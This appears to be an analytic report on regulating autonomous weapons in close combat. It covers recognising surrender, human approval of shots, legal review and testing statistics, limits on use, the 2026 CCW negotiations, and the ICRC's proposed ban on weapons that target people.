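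Saxon's discussion of surrender raises the same difficulty. He considers it unlawful to launch an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise surrender, and cites the historian John Keegan on the trenches of the First World War. Face-to-face meetings there tended to provoke hair-trigger reactions, and a peaceful shout from a dark dugout could easily be misunderstood. In this close-quarters combat, even people found it hard to interpret the context that distinguished a surrender from a threat.

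Perhaps Saxon means only the reflex, not everything in close combat. That narrower claim is easier to defend. A defensive system that shoots down a grenade in flight has to react faster than a person can, and its target is not a person who might be surrendering. But soldiers clearing a house often have to react by reflex and judge who is wounded, who is surrendering and who lives there within the same second. A weapon cannot take over their reflexes without some way to handle those judgements.

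Human slowness is therefore a reason to leave the decision to a machine only if the decision needs no judgement, or if the machine can apply the law at least as well as a soldier. Otherwise, it is a reason not to use the weapon in close combat. Saxon himself argues that as weapons get faster, they should be designed so that people and machines work together, because decisions at machine speed would leave no time to reflect.

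### Limits set beforehand and approval of each shot

People can also restrict a weapon before they switch it on, or require approval before each shot. Neither form of control depends on a supervisor reacting fast enough to stop the weapon from firing.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, recommends combining limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings with supervision by a person who can intervene. The first two are much like the measures the ICRC wants in a treaty. If close combat weakens the supervision, they have to be stricter. For the vehicle in the street, a commander could confine its fire to one marked stretch of road, switch on automatic mode for only ten minutes, and have soldiers check the nearby houses first. These measures would make it less likely that the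 man with the pipe comes into view.

Limits set beforehand do much less to protect enemy soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, because a cordon cannot keep out people who are already inside. They are therefore more convincing for a weapon that can attack only vehicles or incoming drones than for one that attacks people.

A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each shot does not fire if she is slow or distracted, or if she loses the link, whereas one she supervises with a stop button fires unless she intervenes in time. Waiting for approval may let the enemy escape or shoot first, but it keeps a lapse in her attention from killing someone mistaken for a target.

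Human approval helps little if operators give it without thinking. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to UN talks, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little or no judgement. Holbrook's experiments make this a serious concern. If careful examination takes ten seconds, one operator can approve or reject six targets a minute. If the software proposes 20 a minute, either a queue will form or she will be pushed into approving targets without looking at them.

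Requiring a person to approve each target would make a weapon slower than full autonomy, but not necessarily slower than current practice, because soldiers and remote operators already make a decision before they fire. Kogler's soldiers could check a target and shoot within a few seconds. A system that finds targets quickly and then waits for a person could still be faster than that person searching alone. For attacks on people, approval of each target probably offers more protection than a stop button or limits set beforehand, provided that the operator can see the target clearly and has time to refuse. It would still fail to protect a soldier who raises his hands after the operator has approved the shot.

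Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish between direct control, in which the machine depends on a person during use, and indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. Most direct control is impossible when a drone is one second from its target, so a soldier who surrenders at that point depends on indirect control.

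## How can close-combat systems be tested, reviewed and restricted before use?

States have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them, and simple statistics can be used to estimate roughly how many trials a weapon needs. Both are difficult to apply in close combat, because a weapon's software can change within hours while a convincing test takes hundreds of trials. Commanders can reduce the remaining risk by restricting how they use the weapon, but limits on area and duration protect people less in a trench or a street than in open country. In November 2026 states extended their work on international rules by two years, without deciding whether the rules will be legally binding.

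### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. No international body checks the result, and the article does not require states to publish it.

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviewed weapons before the Protocol existed, and its own rules require a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an essay by the US Army lawyer Andrew McKee and the West Point professor Christina Colclough, explains who does this in the Army. A division of lawyers at headquarters carries out the reviews for the Judge Advocate General, the Army's most senior lawyer. They ask three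 questions:

1. Does the design of the weapon cause unnecessary suffering?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it belong to a category that the law prohibits?

If the weapon passes, the lawyers also examine how the Army plans to use it, and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

An armed vehicle that fires automatically at people could probably pass all three questions. Its machine gun is an ordinary weapon, no treaty bans this category of vehicle, and in at least some places only enemy fighters would come into its view. The result depends largely on the planned use, so lawyers' approval of the vehicle for guarding an empty field does not cover using it to clear houses.

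The lawyers also need test results. For close combat, these should show how the software responds to people who are surrendering, wounded or carrying tools, because a vehicle that recognises healthy enemy soldiers perfectly could still respond wrongly to all of these people.

### When does a changed weapon need a new review?

If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the Army's original legal opinion becomes invalid under its rules, and headquarters must review the weapon again. International negotiators have considered a similar test in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The draft calls for a review of any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is likely to have.

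A much larger explosive charge would meet this test, but a new battery would not. Software changes are harder to classify. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy who puts tyres on his tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. Engineers might retrain the software within hours. McKee and Colclough ask when such retraining requires a new review, but do not answer the question.

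There is a good case for reviewing this update, even if the gun, the explosive and the written description of the weapon's use are unchanged. The update is meant to make the weapon attack objects it used to ignore, and some of those could be civilian lorries carrying tyres.

The question could arise often in wartime Ukraine, where one manufacturer reports making up to 20 small changes to its products in a month. Most such changes probably concern parts like antennas and mounts, but someone still has to identify any that affect targeting, and these may not be obvious. A new camera lens, for instance, alters every image that the recognition software receives.

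Small changes can also add up. Suppose a system receives 20 updates in a month, each of which raises the rate of wrong attacks by 5 percent of its previous value, and reviewers accept each update because it is barely worse than the last. By the end of the month, the rate will be about 2.7 times what it was at the start (1.05^20). Reviewers can avoid this by comparing every new version with the version the lawyers originally approved.

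### Proposals to let theatre commands review changes

McKee and Colclough consider the Army's headquarters a single point of failure that cannot keep up with changes at the front. They suggest three remedies:

- Lawyers in combat units could make a first review, with final approval higher up as the weapon matures.
- Headquarters could review the basic system, and the theatre command, which runs operations in a whole region, could review later modifications. The Army would also define more strictly which changes count as substantial.
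- A board at headquarters could set priorities and speed up urgent cases, with software to help sort them.

The case for the second proposal is mainly practical. A lawyer in the theatre knows which tricks the enemy is using and the conditions in which the weapon will be used, and can speak to the soldiers who operate it. If an answer takes months, units may change the weapon without asking. They may also keep using an old version that makes more mistakes, so delay does not always protect civilians.

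But the theatre lawyer advises a commander who wants the weapon now, and may have no engineers or test range. Two theatres could reach opposite conclusions about the same software. Software that sorts the cases could also mislabel a dangerous change as routine, and a busy lawyer might then never look at it.

Letting a theatre command approve updates to a weapon would be easier to defend if headquarters set the limits first. Headquarters could approve the weapon for certain targets and places and specify the tests that every update must pass. The theatre command could then approve only updates within those limits, so it could retrain the weapon to recognise tanks with tyres on them but could not add people on foot to its targets. This would still require tests that someone can complete in the time available.

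### How many trials does a weapon need?

Suppose testers want to know how often a weapon attacks someone who is surrendering, and it holds its fire in all *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make the result less than 5 percent likely, which is what 95 percent confidence means here. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

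| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many trials. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/*n*, so testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a failure rate below 1 percent.

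Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high. If 1,000 soldiers surrendered to weapons that failed this often, the weapons would attack about ten of them.

The results also may not hold in other conditions. Testers can learn little about how the system would respond to a wounded man at night from 300 daylight trials with men raising both hands. To show that the system meets the 1 percent limit for each of four kinds of behaviour in daylight, darkness and smoke, a force would need 3,600 trials across 12 combinations, or 600 hours at the same pace.

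If the manufacturer made 20 changes in a month and each required 300 new trials, testing would take 1,000 hours, but a month has only about 730. If just one change affected targeting and only that change needed new trials, testing would take 50 hours, which a test range could manage in a week. It is therefore very important to sort the changes correctly.

Frequent updates create a second statistical problem. A weapon with a failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a company submits 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. A force that fields whichever version passes may therefore be choosing a lucky version rather than a safe one. The same test can also reject a much better weapon, since one with a failure rate of 0.1 percent still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once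 in 300 trials.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If ten actors each surrender 30 times in the same field, the software may be reacting to their coats and the background rather than to the surrender, and the 300 trials provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones would. The people in the test should vary in clothing, posture and distance, and some should behave in ways the programmers did not expect.

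Testers can save time by recording the trials and running each new version of the software on the recordings. This could take minutes instead of days, and would catch an update that makes recognition worse. The recordings can't show what would happen if an update changed the drone's route, because they only contain what the camera filmed on the old one. Developers may also gradually adjust the software to suit the recordings, so testers should keep some recordings secret from them.

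Simulation has a similar limit. A computer can simulate 30,000 surrenders overnight, but the results show only how the system handles simulated people and smoke. In battle, the enemy also changes his behaviour in response to the weapon, as the tyres on the tanks show.

### Using restrictions to make up for errors

A force can sometimes use a flawed weapon lawfully by restricting it. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical munition that searches for armoured vehicles. In tests it recognises them with 99 percent accuracy, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

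Trumbull proposes changing how the commander uses the weapon. The commander launches it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and programs it to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) from schools, where the buses are probably parked. These limits don't improve the software, but they make it less likely to attack a bus with children aboard. The operator can also choose a smaller explosive charge in a town.

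This works because the testers discovered the problem with buses and buses follow a timetable. If they had tested the munition only on armoured vehicles, they would have found the 99 percent and missed the 10 percent. In close combat, the likely victims are wounded soldiers and frightened residents, whose movements follow no timetable. Night use may even be more dangerous, since more people are at home and their gestures are harder to see.

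The usual restrictions therefore vary a good deal in how well they work at close range.

| Restriction | In a trench | In a street |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Works for tanks and drones, but most targets are people | Works for tanks, less well for the ordinary cars that troops also use |
| Area | Works if friend and enemy are well apart and the weapon knows its position | A line on a map cannot separate a family in the cellar from troops upstairs |
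| Duration | Helps, though a soldier can surrender within seconds | Little help if people keep coming past |
| Number of attacks | Works, and forces someone to look again after each attack | Works in the same way |
| No civilians present | Often realistic after residents have left | Requires a search of every building |
| Human approval | Works with a clear picture and a working link | Works, but walls and crowds hide more |
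| Deactivation | Works only with enough warning | Works only with enough warning |
| Recording | Helps investigators afterwards | Helps investigators afterwards |

The simple model of civilians arriving at random, used earlier for planned and dynamic attacks, can also show when a time limit is useful. If two people an hour enter an area that was empty at the last check, a weapon can stay active for about a minute and a half before the chance of an arrival reaches 5 percent. If six people a minute enter, as on a fairly quiet shopping street, the limit falls to half a second. That is too short for any commander to use, so the realistic choices there are to have a person approve each attack or not to use the weapon.

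Limits on the area where a weapon may attack depend on accurate positioning. Suppose friendly soldiers hold one end of a trench and the enemy holds the other, 20 metres away. If jamming shifts the weapon's estimate of its own position by 20 metres, a boundary drawn around the enemy could move onto the friendly soldiers. The same error would hardly matter over a field several kilometres wide.

A limit on the number of attacks has fewer such weaknesses. If a weapon may attack only once before a person must reactivate it, that person has a chance to see who is wounded or surrendering. The limit requires no map and no judgement by the software. It does not protect the first person attacked. A commander could also evade it by launching 20 weapons at once, so it should apply to the whole group rather than to each weapon.

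Recording an attack can help prevent the next one, though it does not stop the attack being recorded. A ground vehicle can keep its video and a log of who or what chose the target. An attack drone would have to transmit both before it explodes, and jamming may make that impossible.

### Employment principles from the US Army War College

In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders too little guidance on using them. He notes that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the short directive on autonomy. His framework, which is his own proposal and not Army policy, rests on four "pillars".

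- Certification: The Army would put one organisation in charge of doctrine and training, and operators would earn a formal qualification, partly through simulated missions.
- Authority: Policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division or a joint task force might control weapons sent deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones.
- Restrictions: The Pentagon could forbid certain uses, and each staff would work through a checklist that covers flight paths, areas of attack and how long the weapon may operate without contact.
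- Accountability: Units would report and investigate unintended attacks, and a database could share the lessons, as already happens with aviation accidents.

The fourth pillar could help an army find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 3,000 uses may never appear in one unit's trials, but an army that collects reports from every unit is more likely to find it.

Deveraux also thinks that if a trained and certified staff completes the planning for a lawful attack, the commander has exercised enough human judgement to launch. This is more convincing for a planned assault than for firing during an unexpected fight. Before an assault, a battalion staff can draw boundaries, check for civilians and decide which targets to allow, but a platoon surprised in a ruined street has no staff to do this.

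Under one item on the checklist, staffs would record the tactical reasons for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or an emergency. These are real reasons for wanting one, but a unit in any of these situations is also least able to find out who is nearby.

He suggests that early rules could forbid attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and could ban using the weapons over dense city centres. He sees no technical reason why machines could not eventually recognise a fighter by weapon, uniform and location. He would rather prohibit specific uses than publish a short list of permitted targets, because such a list would make the weapons much less useful.

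### The expert group's text of September 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. After three years of work, the expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. Several details below come from automatic United Nations transcripts, which are not official records and may contain wrong words.

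The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in his presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the elements include a definition, prohibitions based on existing law, a requirement for human judgement, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. He called the result "monumental". Austria welcomed the agreement but said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

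The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. The chair put this reading on record in a formal session before the group adopted the text, as the United Nations transcript shows. This could matter for attack drones, because a manufacturer could not take a drone outside the definition by saying that pilots are supposed to choose the targets if the drone can also choose them by itself.

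He also explained that the definition distinguishes a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified, from a category of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice. A weapon that chooses within a category stays inside the definition. The distinction is clear for a column of tanks in a desert but less clear in a trench. A commander may identify the ten soldiers now holding a position, but if others replace them before the drone arrives, the drone might attack ten different people.

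Negotiators argued most about human control. The draft of December 2025 would have restricted target types, area, duration and the number of attacks. It also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or for mechanisms to make it destroy or disable itself. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC insisted that all the control measures then under discussion were necessary and noted that they set no maximum area or time. Canada replied that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

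Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC's position is closer to Singapore's than it might seem, because it said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. An air-defence gun with a narrow target profile could meet that requirement. The same argument would not cover a gun aimed at people in a street, because people, unlike missiles, can surrender.

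Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because, it said, the older phrase suggested continuous supervision. The chair used the new order in his proposals. Israel's reading allows people to exercise judgement entirely through design, planning and activation, with nobody watching the weapon afterwards.

The chair removed a paragraph on manufacture during the last week. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for small numbers for training and countermeasures. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, though Brazil expected future work to settle the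 issue.

The text also calls for legal reviews. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. It added that the text creates no new legal duties and does not require anyone to share source code or training data. If other states read the text the same way, it will give them no means of checking one another's tests.

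### The October vote and the November conference

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, then approved a resolution in October 2026 that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly had asked only for the expert group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". Neither resolution compels a state to accept a treaty. The First Committee decides by majority vote, so it could approve a request that had no chance of consensus in the CCW.

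The CCW's five-yearly review conference followed, running from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Brazil and six other states formally proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, but failed to get agreement.

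The conference instead told the expert group to develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" in one press translation and "elaborate" in others, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed regulation and that about 100 states supported it.

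Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because states now have a common text and a deadline, but any of them can still block a protocol in 2028.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, which draws on the Guardian. Ukraine's position is notable because it has published more evidence of using armed robots at close range than any other country.

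### What the proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons would cover

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions that the CCW has not accepted. It would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and of any other weapon whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

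The second addition would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. This is meant to prevent, for example, a strike on a bus that had carried troops but had since returned to civilian service.

The ICRC's case rests mostly on the difficulty of recognising civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also gives two reasons that do not depend on battlefield conditions. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify the weapons.

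The two rules together would affect the systems used at close range as follows.

| System | Probable result under the ICRC's rules |
|---|---|
| Ground robot whose operator aims and fires | Allowed |
| Rifle sight that times a shot at a person whom the soldier has marked | Allowed |
| Attack drone that steers into a soldier whom the pilot has chosen | Allowed, unless it can switch to another person by itself |
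| Gun that fires automatically at anyone in a street | Banned |
| Munition that searches for tanks | Allowed, even though the tank has a crew |
| Munition that searches for any pickup truck | Outside the anti-personnel ban, but forbidden by the limit to objects that are military by nature |
| Gun that automatically shoots down small drones | Probably allowed, but civilian drones that troops have adapted could cause disputes |

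The ban would therefore remove few of the weapons known to be in use, because a person still chooses the target in almost every documented case. In future, however, a platoon that lost its radio link could not leave a gun to defend a trench autonomously against infantry. The platoon would need a cable, a nearby operator or soldiers in the trench.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends partly on whether the enemy also accepts the ban. If only one side accepted it, the other could jam that side's remotely operated guns while its own guns continued to fire. Controlling weapons through optical fibre would reduce this disadvantage.

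Enforcement would also be difficult. A software update could make a drone that tracks a soldier chosen by its pilot select soldiers by itself, without visibly changing the drone. The ICRC's wording covers weapons that a state designs to do this and weapons that a unit merely uses this way. Inspectors might be able to tell from the software what a weapon was designed to do, if the state let them see it, but they would need battlefield records to establish how it was used.

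### The objections

Russia objects to all new rules, not only to the ban. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons fully, that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how people control the weapons. He added that the weapons could reduce harm. Turkey accepted the September elements on the understanding that they should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Journalists reported that the United States also opposed binding rules in general at the November conference.

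Existing law prohibits attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, whatever the weapon, but it leaves each state to decide before an attack whether its weapon is reliable enough. A state could easily get this wrong in good faith, because a hundred trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent. A ban would take that decision away from states for weapons whose mistakes kill people the law protects.

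Deveraux's preference for judging weapons in context gives military critics of broad bans a better argument. An autonomous gun covering a minefield that no civilian can reach is less dangerous than one in a market, yet the ICRC's rule would forbid both. A narrower rule might allow the gun at the minefield for a short time, under a named commander. But soldiers can be wounded or try to surrender in a minefield too, and such an exception would depend on how each commander described the place. States that want to keep it would at least have to show through trials how often the gun would shoot people who are surrendering or lying wounded.

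## Should close-combat uses be studied separately?

Some problems of close combat deserve separate study, but distance is a poor way to define them. Researchers know least about attacks on people in which someone has only seconds to judge whether those people are still lawful targets. Such attacks are common in close combat, but a drone operator many kilometres away can face the same decision.

### What surveys of autonomous weapons cover

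One argument for separate study is that air defence, loitering munitions and planned strikes dominate research on military autonomy. The best-known survey is SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), which Sari still cites as the general reference in 2026. By April 2017 SIPRI had recorded 381 military systems, 221 of them in the air and 90 on land. In 154 of them, software helped to find, track or attack targets:

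- 50 recommended targets to an operator, who decided whether to attack.
- 49 could attack without direct human involvement.
- 31 recommended targets, but SIPRI could not establish whether they could also attack by themselves.
- 24 gathered information about targets for others, and 23 of these carried no weapon.

Most of the 49 systems protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, could find and attack targets by themselves. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons whose software was designed to detect people, and SIPRI found three models. Two could reportedly only alert an operator. The third, the South Korean Super aEgis II, could supposedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, and its makers originally designed it to fire by itself.

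SIPRI never claimed that its list was complete, and its method explains part of this pattern. The survey left out loitering munitions that fly for less than 30 minutes, such as the American Switchblade, although infantry squads can carry the smallest of these in a backpack. It also focused on 12 large arms-producing countries, which did not include Ukraine or Turkey.

Later lists look similar. Watts and Bode (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated, and their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) covered 24 loitering munitions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives 26 examples of military AI: nine aircraft or drones, seven command systems, six land systems and four sea systems. Two of the six land systems are for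 stopping drones. The 26 systems are only examples, so their proportions are weak evidence.

Close combat does appear in collections of autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, shows six systems from its database, Autonomous Weapons Watch, in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). Two are ground robots, and a third is the Lanius drone, which searches buildings.

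The claim is therefore right about air defence and loitering munitions, mainly because forces have used autonomy there. According to the ICRC (2026), autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, although forces are loosening those limits. The claim is weaker for planned strikes, which surveys of weapons largely miss because the automation is in the software that helps choose the target. Stewart and Hinds (2023) observed in *Algorithms of war* that this kind of AI had received less attention than autonomous weapons.

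Counting models is also a crude way to measure a field, because one model of cheap attack drone may carry out more attacks in a month than all three sentry guns ever have. The surveys leave out a good deal of research on close combat, including the experiments on target identification and the legal debate about surrender. But the experiments did not involve autonomous weapons, and the lawyers and philosophers have few measurements of how well soldiers or machines recognise surrender.

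### Arguments close to a call for separate study

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that the overlap between military command and human-robot interaction "warrants its own field of inquiry". It calls the area underserved and approaches it through mission command, in which subordinates are given an aim and decide how to achieve it. The argument applies to a sergeant with an armed robot, but it applies equally to a ship or an air force.

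Article 36 instead treats the targeting of people as a separate regulatory issue, because civilians and people hors de combat have legal protections. This category would include a long-range munition that finds and attacks soldiers, but not a gun that shoots only at tanks from 200 metres.

Sparrow singles out an even narrower problem, recognizing surrender, which he considers especially hard for robots. These arguments all overlap with the case for studying close combat separately, but they divide the subject by command, target or task rather than by range.

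### Which problems are peculiar to close combat?

The case for studying close combat separately combines five claims, which hold to different degrees for dynamic air strikes.

**The targets are people.** Many air strikes also target people, including the men Israeli officers said Lavender had marked. But a trench fight, unlike a single bomb strike, may last long enough for some of the soldiers to surrender or lose consciousness.

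Soldiers in close combat have little time to decide, but air defence crews often have no more. SIPRI reports that Britain's Rapier missile took six seconds from detection to launch. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's Aegis system had correctly reported that it was climbing and sending a civilian signal. The officers were under stress and believed that an attacking aircraft was diving towards them. Dynamic air strikes usually allow minutes, but mistaken expectations can mislead people there too.

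**Junior soldiers decide whether to fire.** This is the feature closest to being unique to close combat. A patrol under fire can shoot without asking anyone. A sergeant may request an air strike and describe the target, but an officer must approve it.

Infantry fights have always left poor records, but robots may leave better ones. A remotely operated vehicle sends video to its operator, who can save it, so an attack by robots may be easier to reconstruct than one by soldiers. Strikes by attack drones are harder to reconstruct because the drones' logs may not survive the impact.

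**Use is growing before rules exist.** Ukraine's monthly ground-robot missions rose more than tenfold in under a year, though nearly all were supply or evacuation trips. Decision-support software spread just as quickly in the war with Iran. Growth ahead of rules is a reason to start research soon, but it does not show that close-combat uses should be studied separately.

What distinguishes close combat is mainly the combination, as a few typical cases show.

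| Situation | Target | Time for the last decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's air defence | Missile or aircraft | Seconds | A trained crew under a commander |
| Dynamic air strike | People, vehicles or buildings | Usually minutes | An officer with authority over engagements |
| Tank's active protection system | Incoming projectile | Often under a second | The crew, when they switch it on |
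| Assault on a trench | Mostly people | Seconds | A soldier or the immediate commander |

An active protection system detects an anti-tank missile or rocket and destroys it before it hits the vehicle. SIPRI found 17 models, all designed to work without human approval. Israel used one, Trophy, in Gaza in 2014. Such a system is by definition an autonomous weapon in close combat, but it has more in common with air defence because it targets munitions rather than people, who can surrender. However, it endangers people beside the tank, which was one of the American military's concerns about such systems. A useful research category would therefore include the danger to those bystanders but treat intercepting a rocket as a different problem from attacking a soldier.

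### Earlier phases of targeting may matter more

SIPRI (2025) notes that autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems work across several phases. For this reason, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators, armed forces and engineers to look beyond autonomous weapons, much as Ekelhof did in 2018. A new field devoted to the last few seconds of an attack could draw attention away from mistakes people make weeks earlier.

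Those mistakes can also kill more people at once. The error at Minab killed more than 150, whereas a soldier who mistakes a pipe for a rifle may kill one. Small errors could still add up to a larger total, but they are harder to count because an investigator would have to trace each death to the decision that caused it, which took the Pentagon months for a single school.

This is a good reason to spend more on studying target lists and databases, but that work does not replace research on close combat. An accurate target list does not protect a soldier who raises his hands in front of a drone. The two subjects also partly overlap. SIPRI notes that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support can blur in practice. A drone that proposes a target to a pilot who has three seconds to answer is one example.

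### Most ground robots have a human operator

One could reasonably ask whether close combat yet involves enough autonomy to study. In 2017 SIPRI found that most self-driving ground systems could operate only in mapped places that changed little. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reported that ground vehicles still needed a person to steer them, while makers of loitering munitions had greatly expanded production. Since then, ground vehicles in Ukraine have made longer trips on their own, but people still do the aiming and firing.

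One argument for studying close-combat uses separately is that remote operation is the main alternative to autonomy at close range, so researchers need to know how often remote operators make mistakes. Researchers can measure this now, but if armies automate first, it may be too late to find a comparable group of operators.

Human control may be a setting rather than a permanent feature. Prospective buyers of the Super aEgis II gun worried that it would make mistakes, so its manufacturer, DODAAM, added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before ordering it to fire. The company says that every customer uses that mode. The original mode, in which nobody supervises the gun, remained available.

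The objection does limit what researchers can learn. Apart from mines, there is no well-confirmed case of a weapon choosing a person by itself in close combat, so researchers cannot study how often such weapons fail in battle. They can still study the tasks these weapons would have to perform.

### Much of the data is secret or self-interested

In 2017, SIPRI tried to find three independent sources for each system but often could not, so it graded the reliability of its information. Watts and Bode relied partly on manufacturers' brochures. Much of the public evidence on close combat comes from units that want recruits and donations, or from their enemies.

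Every branch of military autonomy has this problem. Air defence has some well-documented accidents, such as the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, which let outsiders compare what a system reported with what its crew believed. Outsiders could get similar evidence about a platoon's drones only if its army released it.

Experiments avoid part of the difficulty because the researchers produce the data. An experiment can show that operators miss surrenders under certain conditions, but it cannot show how many they have missed in Ukraine, and no study design can fully replace access to military records.

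### A separate category could legitimise weapons or divide the rules

Suppose researchers publish a test for recognising surrender, and an autonomous gun correctly does not fire in 99 percent of trials. The manufacturer could advertise the gun as meeting the accepted standard, even though it would still shoot some people who surrendered. Campaigners who want to ban such weapons have reason to worry that a test would shift the debate from whether to allow them to how well they must perform.

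But a separate category can also lead to stricter rules. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines and leaves anti-vehicle mines to other law, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes a similar distinction. If researchers found that every tested system often shot the wounded, their results would support the ban. Researchers can reduce the first risk by publishing failures as well as successes and by not setting a pass mark, but they cannot control how governments use their figures.

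Separate rules for close combat carry another danger, because a state could argue that infantry drones belong in whichever forum it expects to achieve least. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025, while the General Assembly arranged further exchanges on military AI for 2026. States would also have to define close combat and set different limits for weapons such as rifles and tank guns.

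Researchers have proposed different ways to divide the subject. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would single out weapons that depend on machine learning and contribute to decisions about lethal force. This category could include both an infantry drone and Maven but exclude the Harpy, whose simpler tracking they consider predictable. In 2017 SIPRI recommended organising the talks around functions instead of types of weapon.

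Researchers can still study close combat separately while lawyers keep one set of rules for all weapons. A treaty could require forces to respect surrender whichever weapon they use against people, and researchers could study how hard that is in a trench. The danger of treating close combat separately would become serious mainly if governments made it a special case in a treaty.

### Studies that could settle something

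Four kinds of study would help to answer the open questions.

| Study | Measure | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise with surrendering and wounded role-players | Share of protected people whom participants "shoot", and the delay before they stop | Soldiers on foot, remote operators, and remote operators whose software proposes targets | Nobody fears for their life |
| Controlled test of aids | Wrong shots, missed threats, and the share of the aid's errors that soldiers catch | The same soldiers with and without the aid | The aid fails more often than it would in service |
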